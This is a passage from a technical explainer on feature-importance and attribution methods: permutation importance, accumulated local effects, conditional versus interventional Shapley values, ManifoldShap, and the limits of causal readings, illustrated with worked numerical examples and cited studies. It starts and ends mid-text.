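This formula does not include the correlation between features. A feature that is uniform between 0 and 1 has variance 1/12, so a coefficient of 1 gives an importance of about 0.167 however strongly the features are correlated.

The same calculation applies to the true function, which is also linear here. Shuffling produces the same strange inputs for it, but the true function is correct at those inputs too, so strange inputs alone don't distort the ranking. A flexible learner alone doesn't either, since the forest and the network did well with independent features. The ranking went wrong only when a flexible learner had to predict in regions that had no data because the features were dependent.

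The linear model was safe partly because the true relationship was linear, so the coefficients learned from the data also held in the regions without data. Features with a correlation of 0.9 vary separately enough for the data to determine both coefficients, unlike the identical features in the earlier linear example.

### How a random forest fills the empty corners

Hooker and Mentch use a smaller example to trace the forest's error. The response is x₁ plus a little noise, x₂ has no effect on it, and the two features again have a correlation parameter of 0.9. The 200 observations lie near the diagonal of a square, from low values of both features at the bottom left to high values of both at the top right, leaving the other two corners empty.

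A decision tree divides the square with vertical and horizontal cuts until each rectangular piece, or leaf, contains only a few observations. It predicts the average response of those observations everywhere in the leaf. Some cuts are on x₂ even though it is irrelevant, because x₂ predicts the response nearly as well as x₁ along the diagonal, and because a random forest chooses the feature for each cut from a random subset.

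The leaves cover the whole square, so one must cover the empty corner at the bottom right, where x₁ is high and x₂ is low. Every leaf contains training observations, so this leaf must stretch from the corner to the diagonal. It may run up the right-hand edge to observations with a high x₁, whose average response is about right for the corner. Or it may run along the bottom edge to observations with a low x₁, in which case the tree predicts a low response where the true one is high.

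Suppose an observation at (0.9, 0.9) has a response of 0.9. Shuffling x₂ might move it to (0.9, 0.1), where the right answer is still 0.9. If 70% of the trees predict 0.9, the average of observations at the right-hand edge, and 30% predict 0.1, the average at the bottom, the forest returns 0.66. The prediction has got worse, so x₂ receives some importance. If the features were independent, each leaf near (0.9, 0.1) would contain nearby observations, and the prediction would hardly change.

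This explains why an irrelevant feature gains importance, but not why both correlated features gained it in the ten-feature simulation. Hooker and Mentch add that x₁ and x₂ produce a strong combined signal because they rise and fall together. The forest therefore splits on them more often, which also reduces its usual tendency to flatten the relationship near the edges of the data.

Neural networks fail differently. When the researchers trained 100 networks on data of this kind, the networks' predictions varied more from one network to another the farther the inputs were from the diagonal. Permutation importance squares the changes in prediction, so random fluctuations in either direction increase it.

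### Following the data in small steps

One way to avoid the empty corners is to change the feature by only a little at a time. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, calls his version accumulated local effects (ALE). The algorithm has four steps:

1. Divide the range of feature j into K intervals with boundaries z₀ < z₁ < … < z_K, usually so that each contains about the same number of observations.
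2. For each observation in interval k, keep its other features rᵢ and compute f(z_k, rᵢ) − f(z_{k−1}, rᵢ), the change in output from one end of the interval to the other.
3. Average these changes within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the first interval to the one containing x, then subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero over the data.

Suppose the four observations are (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), and the true function is x₁ + x₂². A fitted model matches it wherever the features differ by at most 1 but returns 0 elsewhere. Boundaries at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on x₁ put one observation in each interval. For the third observation, the change in the model's output across the interval is f(3, 3) − f(2, 3) = 12 − 11 = 1. The term x₂² is 9 in both outputs and cancels. The other three changes are also 1.

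| x₁ | Conditional average | Partial dependence of the true function | Partial dependence of the fitted model | ALE of the fitted model, before centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8.5 | 1.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 9.5 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 12 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 20 | 11.5 | 8.25 | 4 |

Only the slopes matter, because each curve can move up or down by a constant. The true effect of x₁ rises by 1 at each step. The conditional average rises by 18 in total because it includes the growth of x₂². The fitted model's partial dependence rises and then falls, because it averages over inputs such as (4, 1), where the model returns 0. The ALE curve has the right slope throughout.

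Apley's experiments used 200 observations close to the line x₂ = x₁ and the same true function. He fitted neural networks to 50 simulated datasets, using settings that gave close to the theoretical maximum accuracy in cross-validation, which tests a model on held-out portions of the data. The ALE curves were close to the true effects every time, while many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to use. ALE also takes less computation, because it needs only two model evaluations per observation, however many intervals there are, while a partial dependence plot with 50 points needs 50. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), a paper on rule-based prediction, applies ALE with 20 intervals per feature to a model of survival times.

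An ALE curve is harder to interpret when features interact. Let f = x₁x₂, where both features are standard normal with correlation ρ. The partial dependence on x₁ is zero everywhere, because x₂ averages zero. The local effect of x₁ is x₂, which averages ρx₁ among observations with a given x₁. Accumulating this average gives a parabola proportional to ρ(x₁² − 1). Apley considers it unclear which answer is more meaningful and recommends looking at the interaction itself. The ALE curve depends on the data as well as on f. It joins small changes measured on different observations, so when features interact, its total rise may not equal the effect of moving any one observation across the whole range.

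### Conditional permutation, knockoffs and retraining

For importance scores, one remedy is conditional permutation, which replaces feature j with a random draw from its distribution given the other features. In practice, an analyst can group rows with similar values of the other features and shuffle only within each group, so a pregnancy value would move between women of similar age but never to a man. When many features are correlated, however, the groups must be broad to contain enough rows, so shuffling again produces some unrealistic combinations.

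Knockoffs are synthetic copies of the features that statisticians designed to limit the share of irrelevant features among those a selection procedure picks. Statisticians construct the copies without using the response, and swapping any feature with its copy leaves the joint distribution of all the features and copies unchanged. An analyst can replace feature j with its copy and measure the loss in accuracy. The resulting row still follows the original feature distribution, but constructing such copies requires a good model of that distribution.

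Retraining avoids strange inputs by changing the model. The analyst deletes feature j, trains again and records how much accuracy falls. Some researchers shuffle the column before retraining instead of deleting it, so both models have the same number of inputs. Others have retrained image classifiers on pictures with pixels erased. Hooker and colleagues recommend replacing the feature with a conditional draw and then retraining. They warn that retraining can give surprising results, because adding a shuffled feature sometimes improves accuracy when the data are very noisy.

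These remedies measure something different from the original score. For a linear model, Hooker and Mentch prove that conditional permutation and the retraining methods give nearly the same score, apart from a constant factor. That score depends on the part of feature j that the other features cannot predict. For two standard normal features with correlation ρ, *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) gives a conditional score of 2β²(1 − ρ²), compared with 2β² for ordinary permutation. At ρ = 0.9, a feature with a coefficient of 1 scores 0.38, less than the 0.5 of an independent feature with half the coefficient.

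When a model is retrained without a feature, a correlated feature can make up for the missing one, so the removed feature gets a low importance score. Hooker and Mentch call this the compensation effect. They found a likely case in hourly bicycle hire records, where temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation but low after retraining. The records also include how warm it felt, which is nearly the same information. A low score for a redundant feature is correct for someone deciding which measurements to keep collecting. The most reliable check Hooker and Mentch know of is to remove or shuffle the correlated features together and retrain.

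Retraining also produces a different model from the one being investigated. The new model's accuracy shows whether the learning procedure could have done without the feature, but the original model may still rely on it heavily.

### Three restricted schemes

In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) propose three ways to keep the new inputs near the data. The first improves on an earlier method that predicts feature j from the other features, shuffles the prediction errors among the rows and adds them back to the predictions. The earlier method can still produce values outside the range of the data. To prevent this, the first method converts each feature to a normal variable by matching quantiles, so that the median becomes 0 and extreme values fall in the tails. It then shuffles the prediction errors on this scale and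 converts the result back, so a new value can't fall outside the observed range. The second uses the same conversion but generates knockoffs instead of shuffling errors.

Both schemes provably reproduce the original distribution if the features have a Gaussian copula. This means that after converting each feature to a normal variable, their joint distribution is multivariate normal, so correlations describe all the dependence. Many datasets don't satisfy this. For example, if two features always lie on a circle around the origin, the average of one given the other is always zero. The first scheme would then treat the feature's whole value as prediction error, shuffle it freely and produce points off the circle.

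The third scheme computes importance from the differences in the ALE algorithm. One index averages the squared differences, and another averages the squared slopes.

The researchers tested all three on the ten-feature simulation, again with 2,000 observations and a correlation of 0.9. They used the conditional score of the true function as the right answer. For x₁ and x₂ this score is 0.033, down from 0.167 when the features are independent. The first two schemes came close to the right answer for the linear model and the neural network, and were more variable for the random forest. The index of squared differences was far from the right values and gave the wrong ranking. The index of squared slopes gave x₁ and x₂ the same importance as x₃, x₄ and x₅, as if there were no correlation.

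This test uses a different standard from Hooker and Mentch's. Ordinary permutation of the linear model gives x₁ about 0.167, which is correct by the coefficients but five times too high by the conditional score. Borgonovo and colleagues found that their neural network also stayed near 0.167, so only the forest showed the inflation that Hooker and Mentch reported for both flexible models. The index of squared slopes was correct for x₁ and x₂ by the coefficients. The index of squared differences has a problem under either standard, because it shrinks as the intervals narrow. For a linear model with K equal intervals between 0 and 1, it equals β²/(2K²), so its value depends on the analyst's choice of K. Borgonovo and colleagues acknowledge that their ALE indices are sensitive to the grid.

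A gap between the ordinary and restricted scores therefore doesn't prove that the model extrapolated badly, since the true function also has a fivefold gap. Their second example, which uses 506 records of Boston housing, provides better evidence. They fitted a linear regression with products of pairs of features, which explained 92% of the variance in test data. Shuffling ZN, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised the loss by about 220. The variance of house values is only about 84, so the shuffled predictions were much worse than guessing the average value for every house. The product terms produced extreme predictions for unusual combinations of feature values. The random forest was much less affected, since it averages training responses and can't predict a value outside their range.

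With the first scheme, the importance of ZN fell to 0.72, but with knockoffs it was still 54. The two values should agree under the Gaussian-copula assumption, so at least one is inaccurate. ZN is zero in most records, and matching quantiles cannot turn such a feature into a normal variable.

### Off-data responses are real properties of the model

Zhu and Apley also object to the conditional scores, because they consider underestimating a correlated feature's importance as serious as extrapolating. They keep the small steps of ALE but link the changes for individual observations into paths across the feature's range, joining observations whose other features are similar. They measure the feature's importance by the variance of the resulting curves. For a linear model, this is the square of the feature's coefficient β times the feature's variance, whatever its correlations with other features.

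They compared this score with ordinary permutation on 10,000 simulated observations with four features. The simulation made x₁ and x₂ equally important, x₃ less important and x₄ irrelevant, with a correlation of 0.9 between x₂ and x₃. A neural network, boosted trees (a sum of many small trees) and a random forest were about equally accurate in cross-validation.

| Model | Score | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
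|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Permutation | 2.31 | 2.32 | 1.58 | 0.03 |
| Neural network | Path-based | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.14 | 0.02 |
| Boosted trees | Permutation | 2.29 | 2.04 | 1.77 | 0.10 |
| Boosted trees | Path-based | 1.65 | 1.56 | 1.17 | 0.04 |
| Random forest | Permutation | 2.29 | 1.87 | 2.01 | 0.15 |
| Random forest | Path-based | 1.69 | 1.65 | 1.24 | 0.04 |

The two scores have different scales, so only the order within a row matters. The path-based scores rank the features correctly for every model, but permutation puts x₃ above x₂ for the random forest. Zhu and Apley count the agreement across models as an advantage of their method. But the three models learned different functions. On test data with independent features, the boosted trees and especially the forest were much less accurate than the network. The permutation scores reflect this difference, while the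 path-based scores largely miss it. Likewise, the forest in Hooker and Mentch's small example does use x₂, although the response it was trained to predict does not depend on x₂.

König, Molnar and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Feature Importance*, accept that breaking dependences leads to extrapolation but argue that it gives more insight into the model's mechanism, which they call highly desirable for purposes such as safety. Suppose the lender's applicants all have either both a job and a car or neither, and the right decision is to approve those with jobs. The model still uses only the job field. Conditional permutation gives that field an importance of zero, because the car field determines its value and so the draw never changes it. Retraining without the job field also gives zero, since the new model can use the car field. Of the three methods, only ordinary permutation identifies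 the field the model uses, because shuffling jobs makes half the decisions wrong while shuffling cars changes none.

That answer is useful if one field might change without the other. A clerk may mistype an entry, an applicant may lie about having a job, or the model may be used in a new city where few people own cars. Hooker and colleagues allow for this use, which they call a model audit, but their own aim is to learn about the relationship behind the data. The answer fails for that aim, and for choosing which features to keep, because the forest's output in a region without data is evidence about the forest, not the response. It also fails to show how much the model gains from a feature in ordinary operation, where the strange combinations don't occur.

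Even in an audit, a permutation score weights the strange inputs arbitrarily. Shuffling produces each combination as often as it would occur if feature j were independent of the rest, and real errors or frauds rarely follow that pattern. König and colleagues partly solve this by letting the analyst choose which dependences to preserve. She could, for instance, keep the link between pregnancy and sex while breaking the link between pregnancy and income. If she knows which faults to expect, she can also build inputs with those faults and look at the individual outputs instead of an average.

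## Which average should stand in for a feature that is left out?

Permutation importance and partial dependence describe how a model behaves over a whole table. An applicant who was refused a loan usually wants an explanation of one decision, such as how much of it was due to income and how much to age. The Shapley value is a popular way to calculate this. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its members. To use it on a model, an analyst has to decide what the model's output would be if only some of the features were present. The conditional average and the interventional average are the main candidates, and they can give different explanations of the same decision.

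### Dividing up a prediction

Suppose n players earn money together, and any subset S of them would earn v(S) without the others. Let the players join one at a time, and credit each player with the increase in earnings on joining. The credit depends on the order, so Shapley averaged it over all possible orders. Player i receives

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all subsets S that don't contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the players in S come before i. With two players there are only two orders, and

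φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({2})].

The Shapley value is the only way of assigning credit to players that has four properties. The credits add up to what the full team earns minus what an empty team earns. A player who never changes the earnings receives nothing, and interchangeable players receive the same amount. The credits are also linear, so a player's credit in the sum of two games is the sum of that player's credits in each.

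For a model, the players are the features of an input x, and the full team's value is f(x). But a model that expects ten inputs can't run on three, so v(S) needs a rule for the absent features. The conditional rule sets v(S) to the conditional average of the output, given x's values for the features in S. The interventional rule sets v(S) to the interventional average, which holds the features in S at those values and draws the absent ones independently of them. Under both rules, v(∅) is the mean output, so the credits add up to f(x) minus that mean.

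Shapley's proof takes v as given, so it doesn't determine which rule to use. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that this makes the uniqueness result meaningless for models, because different choices of v lead to very different explanations. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who created SHAP, the software that made the method popular, defined v with the conditional average in 2017. They then approximated it with the interventional average, which is easier to compute, by assuming that the features were independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional average was the right definition, and that later researchers who tried to improve the approximation by estimating the conditional average made it worse.

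### Credit for an unused feature

Their main example is the version of the lender's model in which half the applicants have both a job and a car, half have neither, and only the job counts. For an applicant with both, the two rules give these values:

| Features present | Conditional rule | Interventional rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Job | 1 | 1 |
| Car | 1 | 0.5 |
| Job and car | 1 | 1 |

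Under the conditional rule, the car receives ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 1/4, although the model never uses it. The job also receives 1/4. Under the interventional rule, the car receives ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0, and the job receives the whole 1/2.

Now suppose another lender approves everyone with a car and ignores jobs. The two models make the same decision about every applicant. The conditional rule gives both the same explanation, with 1/4 for each field. The interventional rule gives the whole 1/2 to the job for the first model and to the car for the second. It can distinguish them only because it runs them on inputs that match no applicant, with a job but no car or a car but no job.

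The rules can disagree even when every input is possible. Let x₁ and x₂ be standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.8, let f = x₁, and take the input (1, 1). The mean output is 0. If only x₂ is present, the conditional rule gives 0.8, the expected value of x₁ when x₂ is 1. The credit for x₂ is therefore ½(0.8 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.4, which leaves 0.6 for x₁. The interventional credits are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, which f does not use. At the input (1, −1), the conditional credits are 1.4 for x₁ and −0.4 for x₂.

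For any linear model, the interventional credit is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), the feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. Correlations between features don't affect this credit, but they do affect the conditional credit. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows this with the model f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1). If the features are independent standard normals, the credits are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have correlation ρ, their conditional credits become 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2, which get closer together as ρ grows.

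### The argument for intervention

Sundararajan and Najmi object that the conditional rule breaks the Dummy axiom, which requires that unused features get no credit. The Shapley value still satisfies this axiom for v, because the car does change v in the table above, but people want it to hold for f. Suppose an organisation has removed a sensitive feature from its model and an auditor checks the result with conditional Shapley values. The feature might still receive a lot of credit, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

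They found the same effect in records of ten features for 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model, which predicted how far the disease would progress in a year, had nonzero coefficients for only three features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The conditional rule also gave credit to the other seven.

In "The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation", Sundararajan and Najmi prefer Baseline Shapley, which replaces absent features with their values in one chosen input, the baseline. They prove that it is the only method with a particular set of properties, including the Dummy axiom, linearity, and a requirement that if raising a feature never lowers the model's output, raising it never lowers the feature's credit either. The analyst can also choose the baseline to make a particular comparison. A refused applicant can't become younger, so a baseline with the applicant's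 own age would leave age out of the explanation and divide the credit among things the applicant can change. When no single baseline stands out, the analyst can average over baselines drawn from the data, which gives the interventional rule.

Janzing and colleagues compared the two rules on linear models, taking βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) as the correct credit. They used simulated normal data with 3 and 10 features, and smartphone recordings of human activity. For each of 1,000 runs on the recordings, they picked four of the 561 features at random and fitted a linear model that predicted one from the other three. The interventional credits were closer to this standard, especially for features with a coefficient of zero. However, βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) is what the interventional rule gives for a linear model, so a defender of the conditional rule wouldn't accept it as the standard. The experiments therefore show how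 much the rules can differ on real data, but not which one is right.

### The argument for staying with the data

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defend the conditional rule. (The data manifold is the region where the data lie.) They object that the interventional rule runs the model on inputs it wasn't trained to handle, where its output may be meaningless. Someone can also change a model's outputs off the manifold without changing them on real cases, so attributions that rely on off-manifold outputs can mislead an auditor.

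Their main test used simulated data, so the correct explanations were known. Each of the 10,000 points had 20 features and a hidden value of 0 or 1. In 99% of the points, all 20 features were noisy copies of the hidden value. In the rest, the outliers, the first five features were copies of the opposite value. A standard outlier detector classified every point correctly, and the researchers then computed Shapley values for the outliers. They counted an explanation as wrong unless the first five features received the five largest credits. With the interventional rule, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. The conditional rule made far fewer errors.

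The interventional rule failed because it created outliers. Suppose we keep ten features of a point whose hidden value is 0 and draw the other ten from a random row. That row has a hidden value of 1 about half the time, and the detector then flags the resulting mixture of zeros and ones. Arguably, the detector should flag it, since such a mixture breaks the pattern in the data, though Frye and colleagues blame uncontrolled behaviour on inputs unlike the data. The rule therefore compares the original outlier with a background full of other outliers, so its five unusual features hardly stand out.

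Their second objection concerns averages over a dataset. For each labelled case, one can divide the probability the model gives to the correct label among the features, then average each feature's credit over all cases. The averages add up to a measure of the model's accuracy minus a constant, so Frye and colleagues read each one as the feature's share of the accuracy. In their example, the features can be thought of as disease severity and treatment intensity, and the outcome as death. Very ill patients receive more treatment and die more often, although treatment slightly reduces the risk at any given severity. The interventional rule gives treatment a negative share, as if the model would be more accurate without it, while the conditional rule gives it a positive share. Frye and colleagues also found a large negative share in a network that classified abalone, a kind of shellfish, as young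 or old from closely related measurements of weight and length.

The negative share of accuracy for treatment correctly describes the program. Entering a high treatment intensity lowers the predicted risk even though patients who receive intensive treatment are more likely to die, so the field on its own moves predictions in the wrong direction. But these patients are mostly very ill, and a share of accuracy should reflect that.

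Frye and colleagues also compared the conditional credits with the results of retraining. They trained a random forest on drug-use survey data to predict from ten yes-or-no features whether a person had ever taken LSD. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. These gains agreed with the conditional credits of the original forest, as expected for a good model. If f(x) is the true probability of the label given all the features, its conditional average is the true probability given the features in S, so the credits measure how well each feature predicts the label. They are evidence about the original model only to the extent that it has learned those probabilities.

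### Choosing by purpose

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice of rule depends on the analyst's goal. They recommend the interventional rule for explaining a particular model and the conditional rule for learning about the process behind the data, and they support this with three experiments.

One study used health survey records of 25,535 people in the United States. The researchers trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was in the records but not in the model, and the interventional rule gave it no credit. When the researchers included it in the list of features to explain, the conditional rule gave it credit and reduced the relative importance of the other four. They suggest this could help detect bias, because a model without a sensitive feature may still depend on it through correlated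 ones, but they add that simply checking correlations could reveal the same thing.

Under the conditional rule, the credit for a feature the model uses depends on which unused features are on the list. This also explains another objection by Sundararajan and Najmi, that the conditional credits for the sum of two models needn't equal the sum of the credits for each. In their example, they explain each model using one feature but explain the sum using two. If they used the same list throughout, the credits would add up, because the conditional average of a sum is the sum of the conditional averages.

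The second experiment used data from LendingClub, an online lending platform. The researchers fitted a logistic regression, whose log odds are a linear function of the features, to predict whether a borrower would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them in that order with their average values. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. This is almost guaranteed for a linear function, because a feature's interventional Shapley value is exactly the change from setting that feature to its mean. The experiment still shows how much an applicant could lose by following the conditional ranking, which may lead them to change a field that the model ignores.

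In the third experiment, Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values, once using the interventional rule and once using the conditional rule. Both rankings recovered more of the 40 causal genes than a random order would, and the conditional ranking did better than the interventional one at every position. When several genes are correlated, the Lasso tends to keep one and drop the rest, which may include a causal gene. The interventional rule gives a dropped gene no credit, while the conditional rule gives it part of the credit for the correlated gene that was kept.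 The conditional rule also gives credit to genes that are only correlated with a causal one, so its ranking provides candidates for laboratory tests but doesn't identify causes.

Changing the model worked about as well as switching to the conditional rule. The researchers fitted an Elastic Net, a linear model whose penalty spreads weight over correlated features, and its interventional ranking also recovered more causal genes than the Lasso's. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. For a linear model, the conditional rule may therefore not be worth the extra computing time, even to someone who wants to learn about the data.

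### Two compromises

Some researchers have looked for a single rule that reflects the model but ignores its outputs far from the data. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, start with Baseline Shapley and multiply each output by the density p of the input that produced it:

v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest) · p(x_S, x′_rest),

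where x′ is the baseline. An input that is very unlikely then has little effect, whatever the model returns for it.

They prove that this is the only rule that satisfies a list of axioms about the model and the density together. One axiom, robustness, requires that if two models differ only where the density is low, so that |f₁ − f₂| · p never exceeds some small ε, their values of v differ by at most a fixed multiple of ε. Both the conditional rule and the baseline rule fail this axiom. The conditional rule fails because when a feature has a rare value, all the inputs that match it have low density, but the conditional average still gives them full weight.

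The other axioms keep their familiar names but change in meaning. A feature the model doesn't use is guaranteed zero credit only if the density doesn't depend on it either. The credits add up to f(x)p(x) − f(x′)p(x′), not to a difference in outputs. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, object that the method therefore explains f · p instead of f. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normals and f = exp(x₁²/2). The density contains the factor exp(−x₁²/2), which cancels f, so the product depends only on x₂ and x₁ gets no credit, even though it is the only feature the model uses.

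Yeh and colleagues compared two income models trained on census records that made the same prediction for over 99% of test cases but differed in low-density regions. From one model to the other, the credit for one feature fell by more than half under the conditional rule and became negative under the interventional rule, but it stayed nearly the same under their own rule. They also ranked pixels by their importance to an image classifier and removed the highest-ranked first. Their ranking reduced f · p fastest, but ordinary Baseline Shapley was better at reducing f itself, which fits the objection by Taufiq and colleagues.

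Taufiq and colleagues keep f and restrict the inputs instead. The analyst chooses a region Z in which the model's behaviour matters, usually an estimate of where the data lie. Their rule, ManifoldShap, is

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z].

This method fixes the features in S, draws the others as in the interventional rule, discards every input outside Z and averages the outputs for the rest. In practice, a classifier trained to recognise Z can supply weights for the average. The credits are linear in f, do not depend on its outputs outside Z, and add up to the difference between f(x) and the mean output in Z. The researchers report that these credits are much less sensitive to changes in the feature distribution than those from other rules that keep inputs close to the data.

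We can use the lender's model to see how each rule treats an unused feature. The table gives the credits for an applicant with a job and a car, both for the original data, in which 10% of applicants had only one of the two, and for data in which every applicant has both or neither. The baseline is an applicant with neither, and Z contains every combination that occurs.

| Rule | Always agree: job | Always agree: car | Original data: job | Original data: car |
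|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Interventional | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Baseline | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Baseline times density | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| ManifoldShap | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |

ManifoldShap matches the interventional rule when all combinations occur and the conditional rule when the features always agree. When they always agree, fixing the car at 1 and discarding applicants without jobs leaves only applicants with both, so the car again gets credit even though the model doesn't use it. No rule that relies only on outputs for real applicants can avoid this for every model, because those outputs are the same whether the lender uses jobs or cars.

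With continuous features, the answer also depends on how tightly Z surrounds the data. For the same normal variables with a correlation of 0.8, with f = x₁ and the input (1, 1), the unused x₂ receives a credit of 0.14 if Z contains all points where x₁ and x₂ differ by less than 2, which covers 99.8% of the data. If they must differ by less than 1, Z still covers 89% of the data, but the credit rises to 0.36, close to the 0.4 that the conditional rule gives.

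### Why conditional averages are hard to estimate

Unlike an interventional average, a conditional average requires the distribution of the absent features given the present ones. This distribution is different for each subset of features, and twenty features have more than a million subsets.

The simplest method is to average the outputs of all rows that match x on the features in S. This works for a few yes-or-no features, but exact matches are rare for continuous ones. If each of x's values occurs only once in the data, no other row matches x on any feature, so the first feature to join S moves v from the mean output to f(x) and the rest add nothing. Averaging over all orders then gives every feature the same credit, whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would have this effect. Accepting approximate matches helps,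 but they found that the credits changed with the tolerance and saw no clear way to choose it.

Frye and colleagues proposed two methods to estimate v(S) from the data. The first trains a generative model to fill in absent features, and the second trains a surrogate network to predict f(x) from the present features alone. They compared the methods by the mean squared difference between f(x) and the estimate of v(S). This error is smallest when the estimate equals the true conditional average, but it can't reach zero because the present features don't fully determine f(x).

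| Data | Interventional average | Generative model | Surrogate | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | unknown |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | unknown |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | unknown |

The surrogate was the most accurate on all four datasets and needed about a tenth as many model evaluations as the generative method, but an analyst has to train a new one for every model.

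Yeh and colleagues doubt both methods. In their tests, the generative model sometimes altered features it should have kept, such as the colour of a bird in an unmasked part of a photo. They also prove that the surrogate with the lowest possible training error reproduces the exact-match average, so a sufficiently flexible surrogate would have the same problem of equal credit. They illustrated this with the model f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, three independent normal features and the input (3, −3, 10). The model does not use the third feature, but hardly any data points have a value near 10 for it. Even with 100,000 data points, a surrogate based on nearby points gave this unused feature more credit than the other two received on average. A method that sampled from a smoothed version of the data needed more than 10,000 points to bring that credit close to zero, while the interventional rule gave the feature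 little credit with only ten points.

The two sets of results are compatible. The surrogate came close to the lowest possible error on the drug data, where ten yes-or-no features provide plenty of exact matches, but failed where there was almost no data. Yeh and colleagues concede that strong regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely, could prevent the surrogate from collapsing to exact matches. But people often want explanations for unusual cases, where a conditional average is least reliable.

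### Confidence intervals and reporting

An estimate this uncertain should come with a margin of error, but software for conditional Shapley values has generally not provided one with proven coverage. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) derives confidence intervals for a score that covers the whole dataset. For each subset S, the method measures the mean squared difference between f(X) and its conditional average given the features in S. A feature's score is how much adding the feature reduces that difference, again averaged over all orders.

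The method uses one part of the data to fit a model of how the features depend on each other, then draws the absent features from that model for the rest of the data. When a difference is estimated from a limited number of draws, its square is too large on average. Gnasso therefore splits the draws in half, calculates the difference from each half and multiplies the two results, which removes the bias.

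In a simulation with 500 observations and five features, the 95% intervals contained the true score between 91% and 96% of the time, depending on the feature. This was an easy test because the dependence model was of the right type and the features were independent, which makes the conditional and interventional rules give the same result. If the type is wrong, the intervals centre on the wrong value, and Gnasso proves a limit on the size of that error.

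A narrow interval doesn't show that the model uses a feature. If f = x₁ and the two features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, the true scores are 0.68 for x₁ and 0.32 for the unused x₂. With enough data, the interval for x₂ would correctly exclude zero, because x₂ carries information about the output. Gnasso presents the two rules as answers to different questions and calls the choice between them unsettled. Recent versions of SHAP's software for tree models use the interventional rule by default.

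In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of 105 works, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions. They think the most important choice for Shapley values is often the value function v, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices alongside results.

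## Does an effect on the model say anything about the world?

A woman who is refused a loan and learns that her salary counted heavily against her may conclude that a raise would get her the loan, or that a raise would make her more likely to repay it. The first conclusion is about the lender's program, and the second is about her finances. Analysts obtain Shapley values and partial dependence plots by running the program, so they can support the second conclusion with these tools only if they make extra assumptions about the world.

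### Questions about the model and questions about the world

Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's true features from the program's inputs. They likewise treat the output as a property of the technical system, not of the outside world. In the world, the attribute that the program predicts may even cause the features.

Zhao and Hastie (2019) give a simple case in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*. Suppose a student's grade depends on the hours she studied, plus some noise. A teacher who knows only the grades can use a regression to estimate the hours, and the estimates may be quite accurate. Raising a grade by a few points raises the estimate, but it doesn't change how long the student studied.

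Tull and colleagues call questions about the program M-type and questions about the world W-type. They suggest labelling an explanation as M-type if it is only about the program, so that users don't mistake "this feature caused the prediction" for advice about what to do.

### A perfect predictor of strokes

Tull and colleagues' main example is a model that predicts a person's chance of a stroke within five years from age, profession, exercise habits and body mass index (BMI). The model gives one person a 15% chance. LIME, a tool that approximates a model near one input with a simpler model, gives exercise habits an importance of +0.2. Tull and colleagues suppose that the stroke model is perfect, so 15% is the true probability for someone with these features. Even then, they consider it foolish to use LIME's output to choose how to reduce the risk.

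Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that a heart condition missing from the records causes strokes and also discourages exercise, while exercise itself has no effect on strokes. The risk is 30% with the condition and 5% without it. Take 1,000 people with the same age, profession and BMI:

| Group | With the condition | Without it | Expected strokes | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 50 | 450 | 37.5 | 7.5% |
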